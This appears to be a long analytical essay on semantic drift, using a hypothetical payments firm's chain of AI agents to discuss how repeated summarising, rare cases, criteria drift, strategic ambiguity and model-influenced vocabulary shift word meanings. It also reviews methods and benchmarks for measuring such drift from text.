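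Suppose the officer tells Agent B in January, "Check with me before you pay a new supplier, at least until the audit is over." B's first summary might be "Officer approves payments to new suppliers", which leaves out the audit. A later summary might broaden this to "All supplier payments need approval" or reduce it to the vaguer "Officer takes an interest in supplier payments". In each case, B has only lost content from the instruction. The label "needs approval" drifts if B starts applying it to every supplier payment while its colleagues still use it only for new suppliers.

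*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of repeated summarising. Liu built 56 small games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played once each and passed on only a 300-character note. This was enough space, since agents given a note of that length stating the rules nearly always succeeded. Yet all six models learned less through notes than with the full history. For most of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did on its fourth attempt.

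Two more conditions separated the possible causes. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores out of 5 in the last four rounds, on the ten games where its notes lowered its scores the most.

| What the agent had from earlier rounds | Score |
|---|---|
| A note whose writer saw only the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length whose writer saw the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
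| Its own history of playing every round | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played throughout, so switching agents caused no loss. Compressing the record once lowered performance by about 0.8 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.8 points, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for a weaker model. Telling agents to revise the old note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference, but longer notes helped.

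Liu also followed individual rules from note to note. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct rule stayed correct in the next note 89% of the time, and a missing rule appeared 14% of the time, because each player brought new evidence. Using these rates, the 0.97 model can allow for recovery as well as loss. If p is the share of rules that a note states correctly, gains balance losses when

0.14(1 − p) = 0.11p,

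which gives p = 0.56. The real notes levelled off at about 50%. Wrong rules were persistent: the next note repeated 60% of them and corrected only 16%.

These results are a good reason to write each summary from the original record. They are a weaker guide to what happens to a preference, because the agents had to work out the rules themselves. Liu attributes the loss to evidence that no single player understood well enough to pass on, whereas the officer stated the preference outright. The paraphrasing experiments suggest that "I'd rather" could become "always", but they used scientific and medical sentences and did not test an agent's memory. It is therefore plausible that recorded preferences become stricter over many summaries, but none of these experiments measured that.

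*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports a related problem in tests of a system that interviews people and answers questions on their behalf. The system's records did not adequately separate what people had said from what it had inferred, and its answers presented both with equal confidence. An agent with such records could mistake its own earlier guess for the officer's instruction.

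Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, use "semantic drift" to mean the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising. They propose that agents check new memories for consistency before storing them, anchor them to a reliable source, and discard stale ones. The design is conceptual and untested, and its rule for staleness would miss some distortions. The rule lowers an entry's weight the longer the agent goes without retrieving it, so if Agent B consulted "All supplier payments need approval" every morning, the entry would never become stale.

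## How people and organisations move the boundaries of a word

People can move the boundary of a word even with its definition in front of them, because what they count as an example depends partly on the other cases they have been seeing. This differs from the case of an agent at the end of a chain of hand-offs, which can misapply a word because nobody passed it the definition.

### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

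In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 coloured dots each, one at a time, and asked whether each dot was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, these students were calling in-between dots blue that they had rejected at the start. Students who kept seeing equal numbers of both colours barely changed their answers, so practice or tiredness cannot explain the shift.

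The researchers then varied the experiment. The numbers of people below include the comparison groups.

| What the researchers changed | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They warned people that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | "Blue" still expanded |
| They asked some people to answer consistently, and offered some of those a bonus | 91 | "Blue" expanded in every group that saw fewer blue dots |
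| They cut blue dots from 50% to 6% all at once | 37 | The same expansion as with a gradual fall |
| They raised blue dots from 6% to 50% | 22 | "Blue" narrowed |
| They used faces, and made threatening ones rarer | 48 | People began to call more of the other faces threatening |
| They used research proposals, and made unethical ones rarer | 84 | People rejected more of the ambiguous proposals |

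The bonus was $10 for each of the five most consistent people, and it seems to have helped a little. The estimated shift was about 30% smaller with the instruction and the bonus than with neither. With only the instruction to be consistent, it was about 27% larger than with neither.

The ethics experiment is the closest to office work. Students played members of a review board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals whose ethics other people had already rated. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

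Levari and colleagues point out that "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer, so their results show inconsistency rather than error. A moving standard is sometimes useful, as when a shopper who finds few yellow bananas starts counting speckled ones as ripe. But a police officer in a quiet town should not start counting jaywalking as assault.

### How a rare case widens a word

A possible explanation is range–frequency theory, according to which people judge a case partly by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and partly by how it ranks among the other cases. Albrecht and Spektor review this and competing theories in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*.

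Suppose payments at the invented firm have risk scores, x, spread evenly from 0 to 1. F(x) is the share of payments with a lower score than x. A compliance officer gives the two influences equal weight:

judgement = ½x + ½F(x),

and calls a payment "high-risk" when the result is above ½. At first F(x) = x, so the boundary is at 0.5 and half the payments get the label.

The firm then installs a filter that stops most risky payments before they reach the officer. Of the payments that remain, only 6% score above 0.5, and the other 94% are spread evenly below it. For scores under 0.5, F(x) is now 1.88x, which makes the judgement 1.44x. The judgement reaches ½ at a score of about 0.35, so the officer labels everything above that score, about 35% of payments, as high-risk. By the old boundary, high-risk payments have fallen from 50% to 6%. The officer's records show a fall only to 35%, and a manager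 reading them would conclude that the filter had mostly failed.

The firm's test for a "high-risk" payment is a serious chance of theft or a breach of sanctions, which does not depend on the other payments. The officer's use of the term has drifted from this test, though it would be consistent if "high-risk" meant "riskier than most".

Albrecht and Spektor cite a later experiment by Levari that gives the theory some direct support. The experiment made one category rarer while adding more extreme examples of it. As the theory predicts, the category expanded less or not at all, because the new extremes made in-between cases look milder. But they also cite experiments in which people's standards shifted when they judged women's body sizes but not men's, a difference that comparison with recent cases alone would not produce.

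Rarity can also narrow a category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most studies of visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, people become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare. They also miss more real targets. An officer who scans long lists for the occasional fraud might therefore narrow "high-risk" instead of widening it. The firm would have to test which way the boundary had moved.

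### The company a case keeps

Albrecht and Spektor also tested whether a program would behave like Levari's participants. They trained a small neural network, far simpler than a language model, to sort numbers into high and low. When high numbers were rare, the network missed 39% of them and almost never mistook a low number for a high one. This is the reverse of what people did with the dots. Unlike Levari's participants, though, the network had learned from correct answers, and a program that learns this way can reduce its errors by favouring the common category.

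The closest tests on language models vary the cases that come before an item but don't make one kind gradually rarer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked four models to score passages from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a search query. Each batch opened with passages that people had either all scored 3 or all scored 0, and ended with passages that people had scored 2. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two LLaMA 2 models gave the final passages lower scores after a relevant opening than after an irrelevant one. This resembles the human result, since middling cases got higher scores when good ones were missing. The larger LLaMA 2 model did the same in the shortest batches but showed a weak opposite effect in the longest. All four models are now several generations old.

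A model's earlier verdicts can also influence its next one. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready to use, either alone or after a run of earlier questions and answers. The history changed the probability of a verdict by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty, and the effect was larger for items the model had been undecided about when asked about them alone.

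Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how many final decisions depend on the surrounding items. They gave models 2,000 social-media comments to judge for harm and 2,000 student answers to grade, in random batches of 25. They then shuffled the items into new batches and asked again. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters changed 11% to 22% of their decisions. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions when the batches were shuffled. On an easier task, giving star ratings to reviews, the smaller models changed only 3% to 4%.

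Some of these changes had a consistent direction. One model, Gemma 4, flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it saw them one at a time and 31% when it saw them in batches. Accuracy hardly differed between the two ways of grading, so it would not have revealed this change. The batches were random, so the experiment did not test what happens when harmful comments become rare.

A language model normally learns nothing permanent from a batch and starts its next conversation afresh, so the effect is context-dependence rather than drift, at least at first. But if Agent A screens payments in batches and saves its labels in a shared file, the labels outlast the batch. Colleagues who use them as examples of what "high-risk" means would carry the accidental boundary into later work, and the group's use of the word would drift.

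### Criteria that change during grading

Writing down the criteria may not stop a word's boundaries from moving, because people revise their criteria as they use them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed this revision in nine industry practitioners who were checking a language model's outputs. They used EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria, has them grade a sample of outputs, and searches for automatic checks that agree with their grades.

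People need criteria before they can grade a model's outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. The researchers called this problem "criteria drift". Some practitioners added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output. Others kept a criterion's wording but reinterpreted it to suit what the model tended to produce.

A reinterpreted criterion is harder to spot than an added one, because the written text stays the same. If a practitioner's idea of a "concise" answer loosens after grading fifty long ones, the first and last grades in the file reflect different standards. An automatic check fitted to the early grades would keep applying the older standard after the practitioner had abandoned it.

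Not all of this is semantic drift. The practitioners probably started with criteria that left many cases open, as Lewis's precedents do, and had to decide when they met the first hard case. A practitioner could check for drift by regrading the early outputs at the end. If only the doubtful ones get new grades, the practitioner has mostly filled gaps in the rule. New grades for outputs that had seemed clear would suggest that the rule itself has changed. The study covered nine people and one tool, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is.

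### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam proposed in *Concept creep* (2016) that a whole discipline can widen its terms. His examples, which are abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice, expanded in two directions. In horizontal creep, a concept takes in new kinds of case. "Bullying" once mainly described what children do at school, but came to cover behaviour in offices and online messages. In vertical creep, a concept takes in milder cases, as when a single unkind act counts as bullying although older definitions required repeated acts.

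Levari and colleagues suggest that the effect they found in the dots experiment may be one cause of concept creep. They mention "aggression", which a 1960 dictionary defined as an unprovoked attack or invasion and which can now include making too little eye contact. If serious attacks become rare, milder behaviour may look aggressive by comparison. This explains vertical creep better than horizontal creep, since a fall in playground bullying would not by itself lead people to apply the word "bullying" to email. The experiment also tested individual students in single sessions, whereas a profession's vocabulary changes over decades. For a discipline's usage to change, other people have to adopt the wider sense, and they may have other reasons to do so, such as new research on the harm that milder acts cause.

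The idea is also hard to test outside the laboratory. To show that people widened "aggression" because aggression declined, a researcher first has to show the decline by counting cases over many years under one fixed definition. Official records may not help, since the people who compiled them may have moved the boundary too.

The evidence for vertical creep is mixed. Xiao and colleagues (2023), including Haslam, tested it in *Have the concepts of "anxiety" and "depression" been normalized or pathologized?* by examining the words that appeared near "anxiety" and "depression" in psychology abstracts and general American texts from 1970 to 2018. If the two terms had spread to milder experiences, the words around them should have become less emotionally severe. They became more severe in both collections, which the researchers suggest may reflect a more clinical way of writing about the two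 conditions. This is only indirect evidence against vertical creep in those terms, since a writer can describe ordinary worry in clinical language.

Much of the criticism is about whether the expansion is welcome. Levari and colleagues take no side, noting that some people see it as political correctness and others as social awakening. A wider concept can be an improvement. If office bullying does the same damage as playground bullying, there is good reason to give both the same name. But the change still makes it harder to compare this year's count of bullying with one from the 1980s.

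### How a technical term loses its definition

A person or group coins a technical term, usually with a good definition. The term then spreads through a wider community whose members do not follow the definition closely, and it can lose that definition within weeks. The programmer Martin Fowler named this "semantic diffusion" in 2006 and compared it to a game of telephone.

In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for programming in which a person lets a language model write the code and doesn't review it. By late March, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) kept meeting people who used the term for any programming with a language model's help. In May, Willison criticised two publishers and three authors for the same mistake. Willison also coined "prompt injection" for attacks that slip instructions into text an AI system will process, but many people use it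 for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

In both cases, the short name spread more easily than its definition, as "verified" did in the chain of payment agents. Someone who sees "vibe coding" in a headline has to guess what it means, and "coding with AI" is a reasonable guess. Later users learn the term from people who guessed. Under Lewis's account of convention, that is enough to establish the new sense, whatever the inventor wrote. Willison, following Fowler, adds that the most popular terms are the most vulnerable to this kind of change.

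Willison's posts contain one well-placed observer's impressions and no counts of usage, so they cannot show what share of programmers had adopted the wider sense. The original sense may also have been less firm than Willison assumed. Karpathy replied that definitions would take some time to settle, and said he used the term for a feeling, which he illustrated with a picture of a dog inspecting a car engine. Some of what Willison saw as a loss of meaning may have been an existing difference between Karpathy's loose sense and Willison's strict one.

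### When different readings help

Groups don't always need the same definition to work together. Star and Griesemer (1989) argued this in *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects*, a history of the early decades of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology. The museum depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators, who wanted different things from it. They cooperated through what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, which keep a common identity across groups but are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way.

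Amateur collectors' maps of California looked like road maps, with trails, campsites and places to collect specimens. The biologists' maps had the same outline but divided the state into ecological zones. Using their own maps, a collector and a biologist could agree that a specimen came from California without learning each other's theory of what mattered about the place.

The museum did, however, require collectors to record in a standard form where and when they caught each animal, so that a biologist could use the specimen later. Because the groups had fixed the details their joint work relied on, they could differ over why a specimen was interesting.

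"High-risk" could work this way at the payments firm. The fraud team might read it as an instruction to phone the supplier, and the finance team as a warning that money may leave the account late. The teams can respond differently to the label and both find it useful, provided they apply it to the same payments. If they also differed over which payments it covers, as Agent A and the officer do by June, the finance team would prepare for delays that never came.

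The term "boundary object" itself became looser as it spread. In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), Star objected that people had reduced the idea to something that different groups interpret differently, which describes almost any object. The original account also required an arrangement for working together, such as the museum's forms, and that arrangement keeps different readings from causing mistakes.

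### When ambiguity serves the speaker

Many words have several related meanings, a property called polysemy, and this is usually innocent. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that polysemy becomes strategic when a speaker benefits from one meaning while remaining able to fall back on another. They call one form of this "glosslighting", in which a speaker uses a familiar word that also has a narrow technical definition. The word evokes its everyday meaning for the public, and the speaker can retreat to the technical one if anyone objects.

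| Term | What the public may understand | The technical meaning available as a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The system perceives or imagines things | It produced a false statement |
| Alignment | The system is in harmony with human values | Its developers trained it on a limited stand-in for those values, such as people's ratings |
| Agent | It has intentions and perhaps responsibility | It is a program that selects actions in response to inputs |

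Glosslighting differs from a boundary object in who benefits. At the museum, collectors and biologists each gained from their own reading, and neither needed the other to be mistaken. In glosslighting, the speaker gains when a listener adopts a reading that the speaker would not defend. For example, an investor who takes "agent" to mean an independent worker may pay more than one who takes it to mean a program that calls a language model in a loop.

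LaCroix and colleagues do not require the speaker to intend deception. They first describe strategic polysemy as intending to convey distinct senses, but then extend it to ambiguity that foreseeably misleads and that institutions reward. The wider version can cover a researcher who sincerely means only the technical sense. It also makes the accusation much easier to bring, since most technical terms borrowed from ordinary language will foreseeably mislead someone. To separate glosslighting from ordinary jargon, a critic would need to show that an audience was misled and that the speaker gained from it. LaCroix and colleagues cite headlines, company descriptions and research papers to show that both senses are in use, but they do not measure what readers took the words to mean.

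A word can have two senses without drifting. "Agent" has long had a technical sense in computer science, as LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge. When an engineer and a journalist use it differently, they may have a standing mismatch that neither has noticed. The word would drift if engineers began to apply it only to programs that seem independent, because those attract funding.

### Renaming AI by executive order

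Governments can also change what a term covers, and the date of the change is known. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes a US executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order doesn't change the legal definition of AI, so the same systems fall under the same rules.

AI researchers have generally used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people across nearly all kinds of thinking. In an agency's documents, the term now covers any system that counts as AI. If a payments firm received federal guidance on "Super Intelligence" in banking, the guidance could apply to the modest program that screens its invoices. A person or an AI agent trained on older text who knew only the researchers' sense might dismiss the guidance as irrelevant.

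In Lewis's theory, a convention needs people to expect the same behaviour from one another. An order like this gives officials a reason to expect the new term from one another, but it gives people outside government no such reason, and they may keep the older sense. The two groups will probably use the same words for different sets of systems. But the order's date is public, so a reader can interpret an agency's documents according to when the agency wrote them, whereas Agent A's change in March came with no such notice.

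The order looks like strategic polysemy, since it attaches an impressive new term to an unchanged and much broader definition. It also resembles a boundary object, because agencies can adopt the name without reopening the law. Which comparison fits better depends on the order's effects rather than its wording. If the public comes to believe that agencies already run systems that outthink people, and the government gains support from that belief, the charge by LaCroix and colleagues would apply.

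### From models back to people

Language models may be changing human vocabulary too, and scientific writing is the best-documented case. Scientific abstracts now contain "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" far more often than they did a few years ago. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words whose rise in abstracts is probably due to language models. They could not establish why models overuse such words. They found no evidence that the models' design or training text was responsible, but their comparison of models was consistent with training on people's ratings playing a part.

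Like the spread of "goblin" in OpenAI's models, these are changes in frequency and not necessarily in meaning. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) examined both kinds of change by comparing 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from July 2023 to the end of 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so few if any of the earlier papers could have been written with its help.

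The frequency of about 13% of the words changed significantly. Some changes, such as the rise of "prompt", reflect new research topics. Others are stylistic, with "utilize" gaining on "use", "comprehensive" on "good" and "subsequently" on "then". To check whether language models were responsible, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from the earlier papers. Many of the general words whose frequency had changed in real papers changed in the same direction in the rewritten passages, while technical terms mostly did not. Since the rewriting did not change the topics, this is good evidence that models contributed to the change in style.

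There is less evidence about changes in meaning. Miletić and Falk estimated these changes from the text surrounding each use, then looked at examples. "Ensure" seems to have narrowed. Older papers more often used it broadly, to mean "make certain" in many contexts, while recent ones favour a sense close to "guarantee", usually about the quality of something such as a dataset. "Utilize" seems to have broadened slightly, from making the fullest use of something to simply using it.

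Both senses of each word existed before ChatGPT, and the balance between them shifted only modestly. In the group of examples illustrating the newer sense of "ensure", 57% came from the later period, compared with about 50% for an even split. For "utilize" the figure was 56%. Miletić and Falk used the rewritten passages to check changes in frequency but not changes in sense, so they have less reason to attribute the changes in sense to models. The field's topics also changed between the two periods, and papers about checking a model's outputs may mention "ensuring" quality more often.

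Neither kind of change shows that scientists now use words differently. An author who pastes in a paragraph polished by ChatGPT can add "utilize" to the published record without starting to use the word in their own writing. Miletić and Falk suggest that authors may also pick up the style from reading it. They may have some reason to, since 20 researchers who compared original passages with rewritten ones tended to find the rewritten ones clearer. To separate a change in people from a change in their software, researchers would need writing or speech that the same people produced without a model's help, both before and after they began using one.

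## Measuring drift from text

Miletić and Falk inferred the senses of "ensure" from the text around it, without asking any scientist what the word meant. A firm could study its agents' messages in the same way. The method assumes that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, an idea that the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth set out in the 1950s. Dubossarsky (2018), in *Semantic change at large*, quotes Firth's version, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

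In *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) compared the adjectives that modified "plane" in English texts from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. "Horizontal" and "vertical" became less common, while "military" and "American" became more common, because "plane" had come to mean an aircraft as well as a flat surface.

### From occurrences to a distance

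The procedure starts with one target word and two bodies of text, such as an agent's messages from January and from June. A language model converts each occurrence of the word into a usage embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence. Researchers then calculate how far the January embeddings are from the June ones.

For two embeddings x and y, the usual distance is

δ(x, y) = 1 − cos(x, y),

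where cos(x, y) is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Let A be the set of embeddings from the first period and B the set from the second, with |A| and |B| occurrences. The two standard measures are

distance between averages = δ(average of A, average of B)

average pairwise distance = (sum of δ(a, b) over every a in A and b in B) / (|A| × |B|).

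Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how the measures can fail. Suppose "plane" occurs twice in each period, once for an aircraft, at (1, 0), and once for a flat surface, at (0, 1). Both averages are (0.5, 0.5), so the distance between them is 0. The four pairs have distances of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the average pairwise distance is 0.5, even though the word's use hasn't changed. The second measure is above 0 only because the word has two senses. An unchanging word with four unrelated and equally common senses would score 0.75.

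The distance between averages has the opposite weakness and can miss a real change. Suppose the two early uses are again at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but both later uses are at (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. Two senses have merged into one, and no later use matches an earlier one. The averages point in the same direction, so the distance between them is 0. The average pairwise distance is 0.29, which is lower than the score for the word that did not change.

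*Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) proposes two measures that match individual uses of a word between two periods. The average minimum distance takes each use in one period, finds the closest use in the other, and averages these distances in both directions. The symmetric version pairs uses one to one, so no use is matched more than once.

| What happens to the word | Distance between averages | Average pairwise distance | Average minimum distance | Symmetric version |
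|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two senses, no change | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Two senses merge into one | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Two senses go from 9 uses and 1 to 1 use and 9 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.80 |

The right answer in the last row depends on the question being asked. If writers are simply writing more about aircraft than they used to, they may be applying "plane" to exactly the same things as before, in which case 0 is correct, even though the other three measures would show a large change.

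### How researchers test the measures

Dubossarsky pointed out in 2018 that researchers had never tested whether cosine distance accurately measured semantic change. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020) ran a competition, *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, that compared programs' results with human judgements about 156 words in English, German, Latin and Swedish.

For the three modern languages, the organisers sampled up to 100 uses of each word from each period. Annotators read pairs of uses and rated how closely their meanings were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). A program then grouped the uses into senses, keeping highly rated pairs together as far as possible. Latin has no native speakers, so the Latin annotators compared each use with dictionary definitions. The work took about 100,000 judgements and 1,000 hours.

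Each word's change score compares the proportions of its senses in the two periods, from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no sense in common. In the organisers' illustration, the telephone sense of "cell" goes from none of 30 uses to 18 of 33, for a score of about 0.60. The German word *Eintagsfliege*, which means a mayfly or anything short-lived, scored 0.66 without gaining or losing a sense, because one of its two main senses rose from 12 uses to 85 while the other fell from 45 to 6. The benchmark therefore counts it as change when people use a word's existing senses in different proportions, even if they do so because they are writing about a new subject.

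Programs had to rank the words by how much they had changed. The organisers compared each ranking with the human scores using rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. The best program averaged 0.527 across the four languages, using an older method that gives each word a single embedding per period. The best program with usage embeddings reached only 0.374. This may be because researchers were still learning to use them, and because the organisers had shuffled the sentences and reduced words to dictionary forms.

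The human scores also rose with a word's number of senses, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.75 in the modern languages and 0.31 in Latin. Ranking the words by the number of senses found in the annotation would have averaged about 0.63, well above the winning program, though it would not be a fair entry because the sense counts and the human scores come from the same judgements. A measure can therefore score well on the benchmark by mistaking many senses for change, which is the fault in the average pairwise distance.

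Results have improved since then, largely because of better embeddings. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested seven languages, including the original four. *Coupled Usage–Sense Processes* (Ezoe and Hisano, 2026) tested English and German with CUSP, a new method that tracks how groups of similar uses move and change size. All scores below use XL-LEXEME, a language model trained to judge whether two uses of a word share a sense.

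| Measure | Goworek and Dubossarsky, seven languages | Ezoe and Hisano, English | Ezoe and Hisano, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.801 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.815 |
| Best result in the study | 0.694 (symmetric minimum distance) | 0.746 (CUSP) | 0.827 (another method that matches uses) |

These differences are too small to establish which measure is best. Ezoe and Hisano tested only 46 English and 50 German words, and the 95% interval for CUSP in English runs from 0.54 to 0.88. The embedding model matters more than the choice of measure. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's tests with general multilingual models, the two standard measures fell to about 0.35 and the new ones to about 0.40.

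The new measures performed best after principal component analysis, which reduces each embedding to the few dimensions along which a word's uses vary most. The distance between averages became almost useless after this step. Goworek and Dubossarsky do not identify the cause, but the usual first step of the analysis may explain it. Subtracting the overall average of a word's uses puts the averages for the two periods on exactly opposite sides of zero, so the distance between them is 2 for every word and cannot be used to rank words. If this is the cause, the failure is weak evidence about how well the measure works on full embeddings.

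A high correlation also doesn't show what changed. Phan-Tat and colleagues counted the words in each grammatical relation to the target, such as the adjectives that describe it. Their method averaged only 0.239 on the 2020 benchmark, compared with 0.583 for a system based on XL-LEXEME, but a reader can see which neighbouring words caused a score. Ezoe and Hisano instead retrieve typical passages from before and after a change. In 258,480 uses of 60 legal words from US court opinions, "expectation" changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s. Earlier passages concerned an expectation of payment, and later ones concerned a "reasonable expectation of privacy", the test for unlawful searches adopted after a 1967 Supreme Court decision. The passages make the finding easy to check and show why a score needs interpreting, since the courts may have used "expectation" in its old sense while hearing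 a new kind of case.

Benchmarks understate this problem because their organisers choose the words and check samples of their uses. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2025 study by Umarova, Lee and Kim, who applied the methods to whole vocabularies. Many of the highest-scoring words were being used for different subjects or in different settings, but their meaning hadn't changed. A firm that searched all its agents' messages for drifting words would have the same problem.

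### Two proposed laws and a control

Some apparent changes in meaning come from the method used to measure them. The best-known dispute about this concerns two laws that Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky proposed in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016). They studied up to two centuries of text in English, French, German and Chinese, and gave each word one embedding per decade, based on the words around it. Separate training runs can place the same word in different directions, so they rotated each decade's embeddings to fit the next decade's as closely as possible. They then measured how far each word had moved.

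The law of conformity states that a word's rate of change is proportional to a negative power of its frequency, so common words change more slowly. The law of innovation states that among words of equal frequency, those with more senses change faster.

Hamilton and colleagues recognized that some of the movements they measured were spurious. Their best method ranked the words that moved most in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s, and they judged seven of the top ten to be genuine changes. "Romance" was in the top ten only because some books carried advertisements on their covers. Another method picked out "male", which had kept its meaning but had begun to appear in discussions of gender equality.

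Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017), in *Outta Control*, argued that a law of semantic change should hold in real historical text and disappear, or at least weaken, in a matched control where no change could have happened. Shuffling texts between periods creates such a control, because each "decade" then contains the same mixture of dates. Any drift measured in the control must come from the method or from chance.

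Dubossarsky and colleagues found that, with controls, the link between a word's frequency and its change in meaning was largely an artefact of the embeddings, and the link between its number of senses and its change in meaning was largely an artefact of frequency. A third proposed law, that typical members of a category change less than marginal ones, was much weaker than earlier work had claimed. They also proved that embeddings based on word counts depend on frequency because of how they are built.

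Chance alone can produce the pattern described by the law of conformity, in which measured change falls as a negative power of word frequency. Suppose a word always has two unrelated, equally common senses, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and researchers sample n uses from each period. The mix of senses will usually differ slightly between the two samples, so their averages will also differ, by an expected distance of about 1/n. A word with 20 uses per period will seem to move by about 0.05 and a word with 2,000 uses by about 0.0005, although neither has changed. The average pairwise distance avoids this error because its expected value is 0.5 for any n, but that 0.5 is also an error, since it comes from the word having two senses and not from any change in meaning.

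These controls show that the original evidence was much weaker than it seemed, but frequency may still affect meaning. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) described the dispute as still open. It also reported that the law of conformity seems to hold between texts by different political actors or in different genres. Since those comparisons do not depend on the passage of time, the pattern may not be a law of change over time.

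Results can also depend on technical choices. Zichert and Simons (2026), in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, describe a 2019 study of the word "racism" by Sommerauer and Fokkens. The word's measured history varied with the type of embedding model and its settings, even when the models were trained on the same texts. A firm could guard against both problems by repeating its analysis with a second model, and by splitting January's messages at random into two halves and measuring the distance between them. The distance between January and June would be evidence of change only if it clearly exceeded the distance between the halves.

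### Weeks of messages instead of centuries of print

One reason agents' messages are harder to study than historical books is that there is much less text. Hamilton and colleagues' largest collection contained 850 billion words, while an agent might write "high-risk" only a few dozen times a month, so chance variation could easily exceed any real drift.

Lin and colleagues trained word embeddings for each of the first eight weeks of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and measured how far words moved from one week to the next. The average distance was 0.226, compared with 0.120 on Reddit and 0.111 on PTT, a Taiwanese forum. A new Reddit forum about vibe coding, included as another young community, scored 0.461, about twice as high as Moltbook. The researchers discounted this score because the forum had grown from 25 documents in its first week to 644 in its sixth. They were probably right, but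 the score shows how much a growing sample can inflate the measure, and Moltbook's score may be inflated too because it was also new.

Lin and colleagues also ran a control that shuffled the material across periods. Moltbook still scored 0.101, nearly half its original figure, while PTT scored only 0.017. Subtracting the control scores leaves 0.125 for Moltbook and 0.095 for PTT, which shrinks Moltbook's lead from about 100% to about 30%. This correction is rough because distances are not strictly additive. The researchers interpret Moltbook's high control score as evidence that its language is more variable in general, but smaller or more uneven samples of each word could also raise the score.

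A second method gave a similar ranking but a much smaller gap. It used XL-LEXEME and the average pairwise distance on each forum's 500 fastest-moving words, and the scores were 0.093 for Moltbook, 0.081 for Reddit and 0.045 for PTT. Within Moltbook and within Reddit, the two methods' rankings of which words had changed most were only weakly correlated, at about 0.10. The study is therefore better evidence that usage on Moltbook is unsettled overall than that any particular word has drifted.

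Its central claim concerns whether a word's movement in one period helps predict its movement in the next, which the researchers interpret as a sign of collective memory. The average correlation was 0.31 on Reddit and 0.17 on Moltbook, where it was no higher than when the weeks were shuffled. But eight weeks provide only seven movements per word, and when the researchers cut a year of Reddit data into eight-week stretches, Reddit's average correlation fell to 0.02, below Moltbook's. With so few weeks, the measure is too unstable to be strong evidence about memory.

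Topics also change quickly. *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) compared tweets about the pandemic with earlier, general ones. Words that were common in the general tweets tended to be stable, as the law of conformity predicts, but in the pandemic tweets, more common words were less stable. The paper presents the second pattern as a new law of semantic change. A simpler explanation is that the most common words in pandemic tweets are the most likely to appear in new contexts, whether or not their meanings change. Similarly, a wave of invoice fraud could change the text around "high-risk" at the payments firm within a week.

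In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) used the program Kopterix to sample posts from the forum Moltbook over two months. Kopterix took up to 750 posts at a time and embedded each post's title and opening with a fixed language model. Because it compares averages of these embeddings, it can detect a shift in the forum's overall content but not a change in the meaning of a word.

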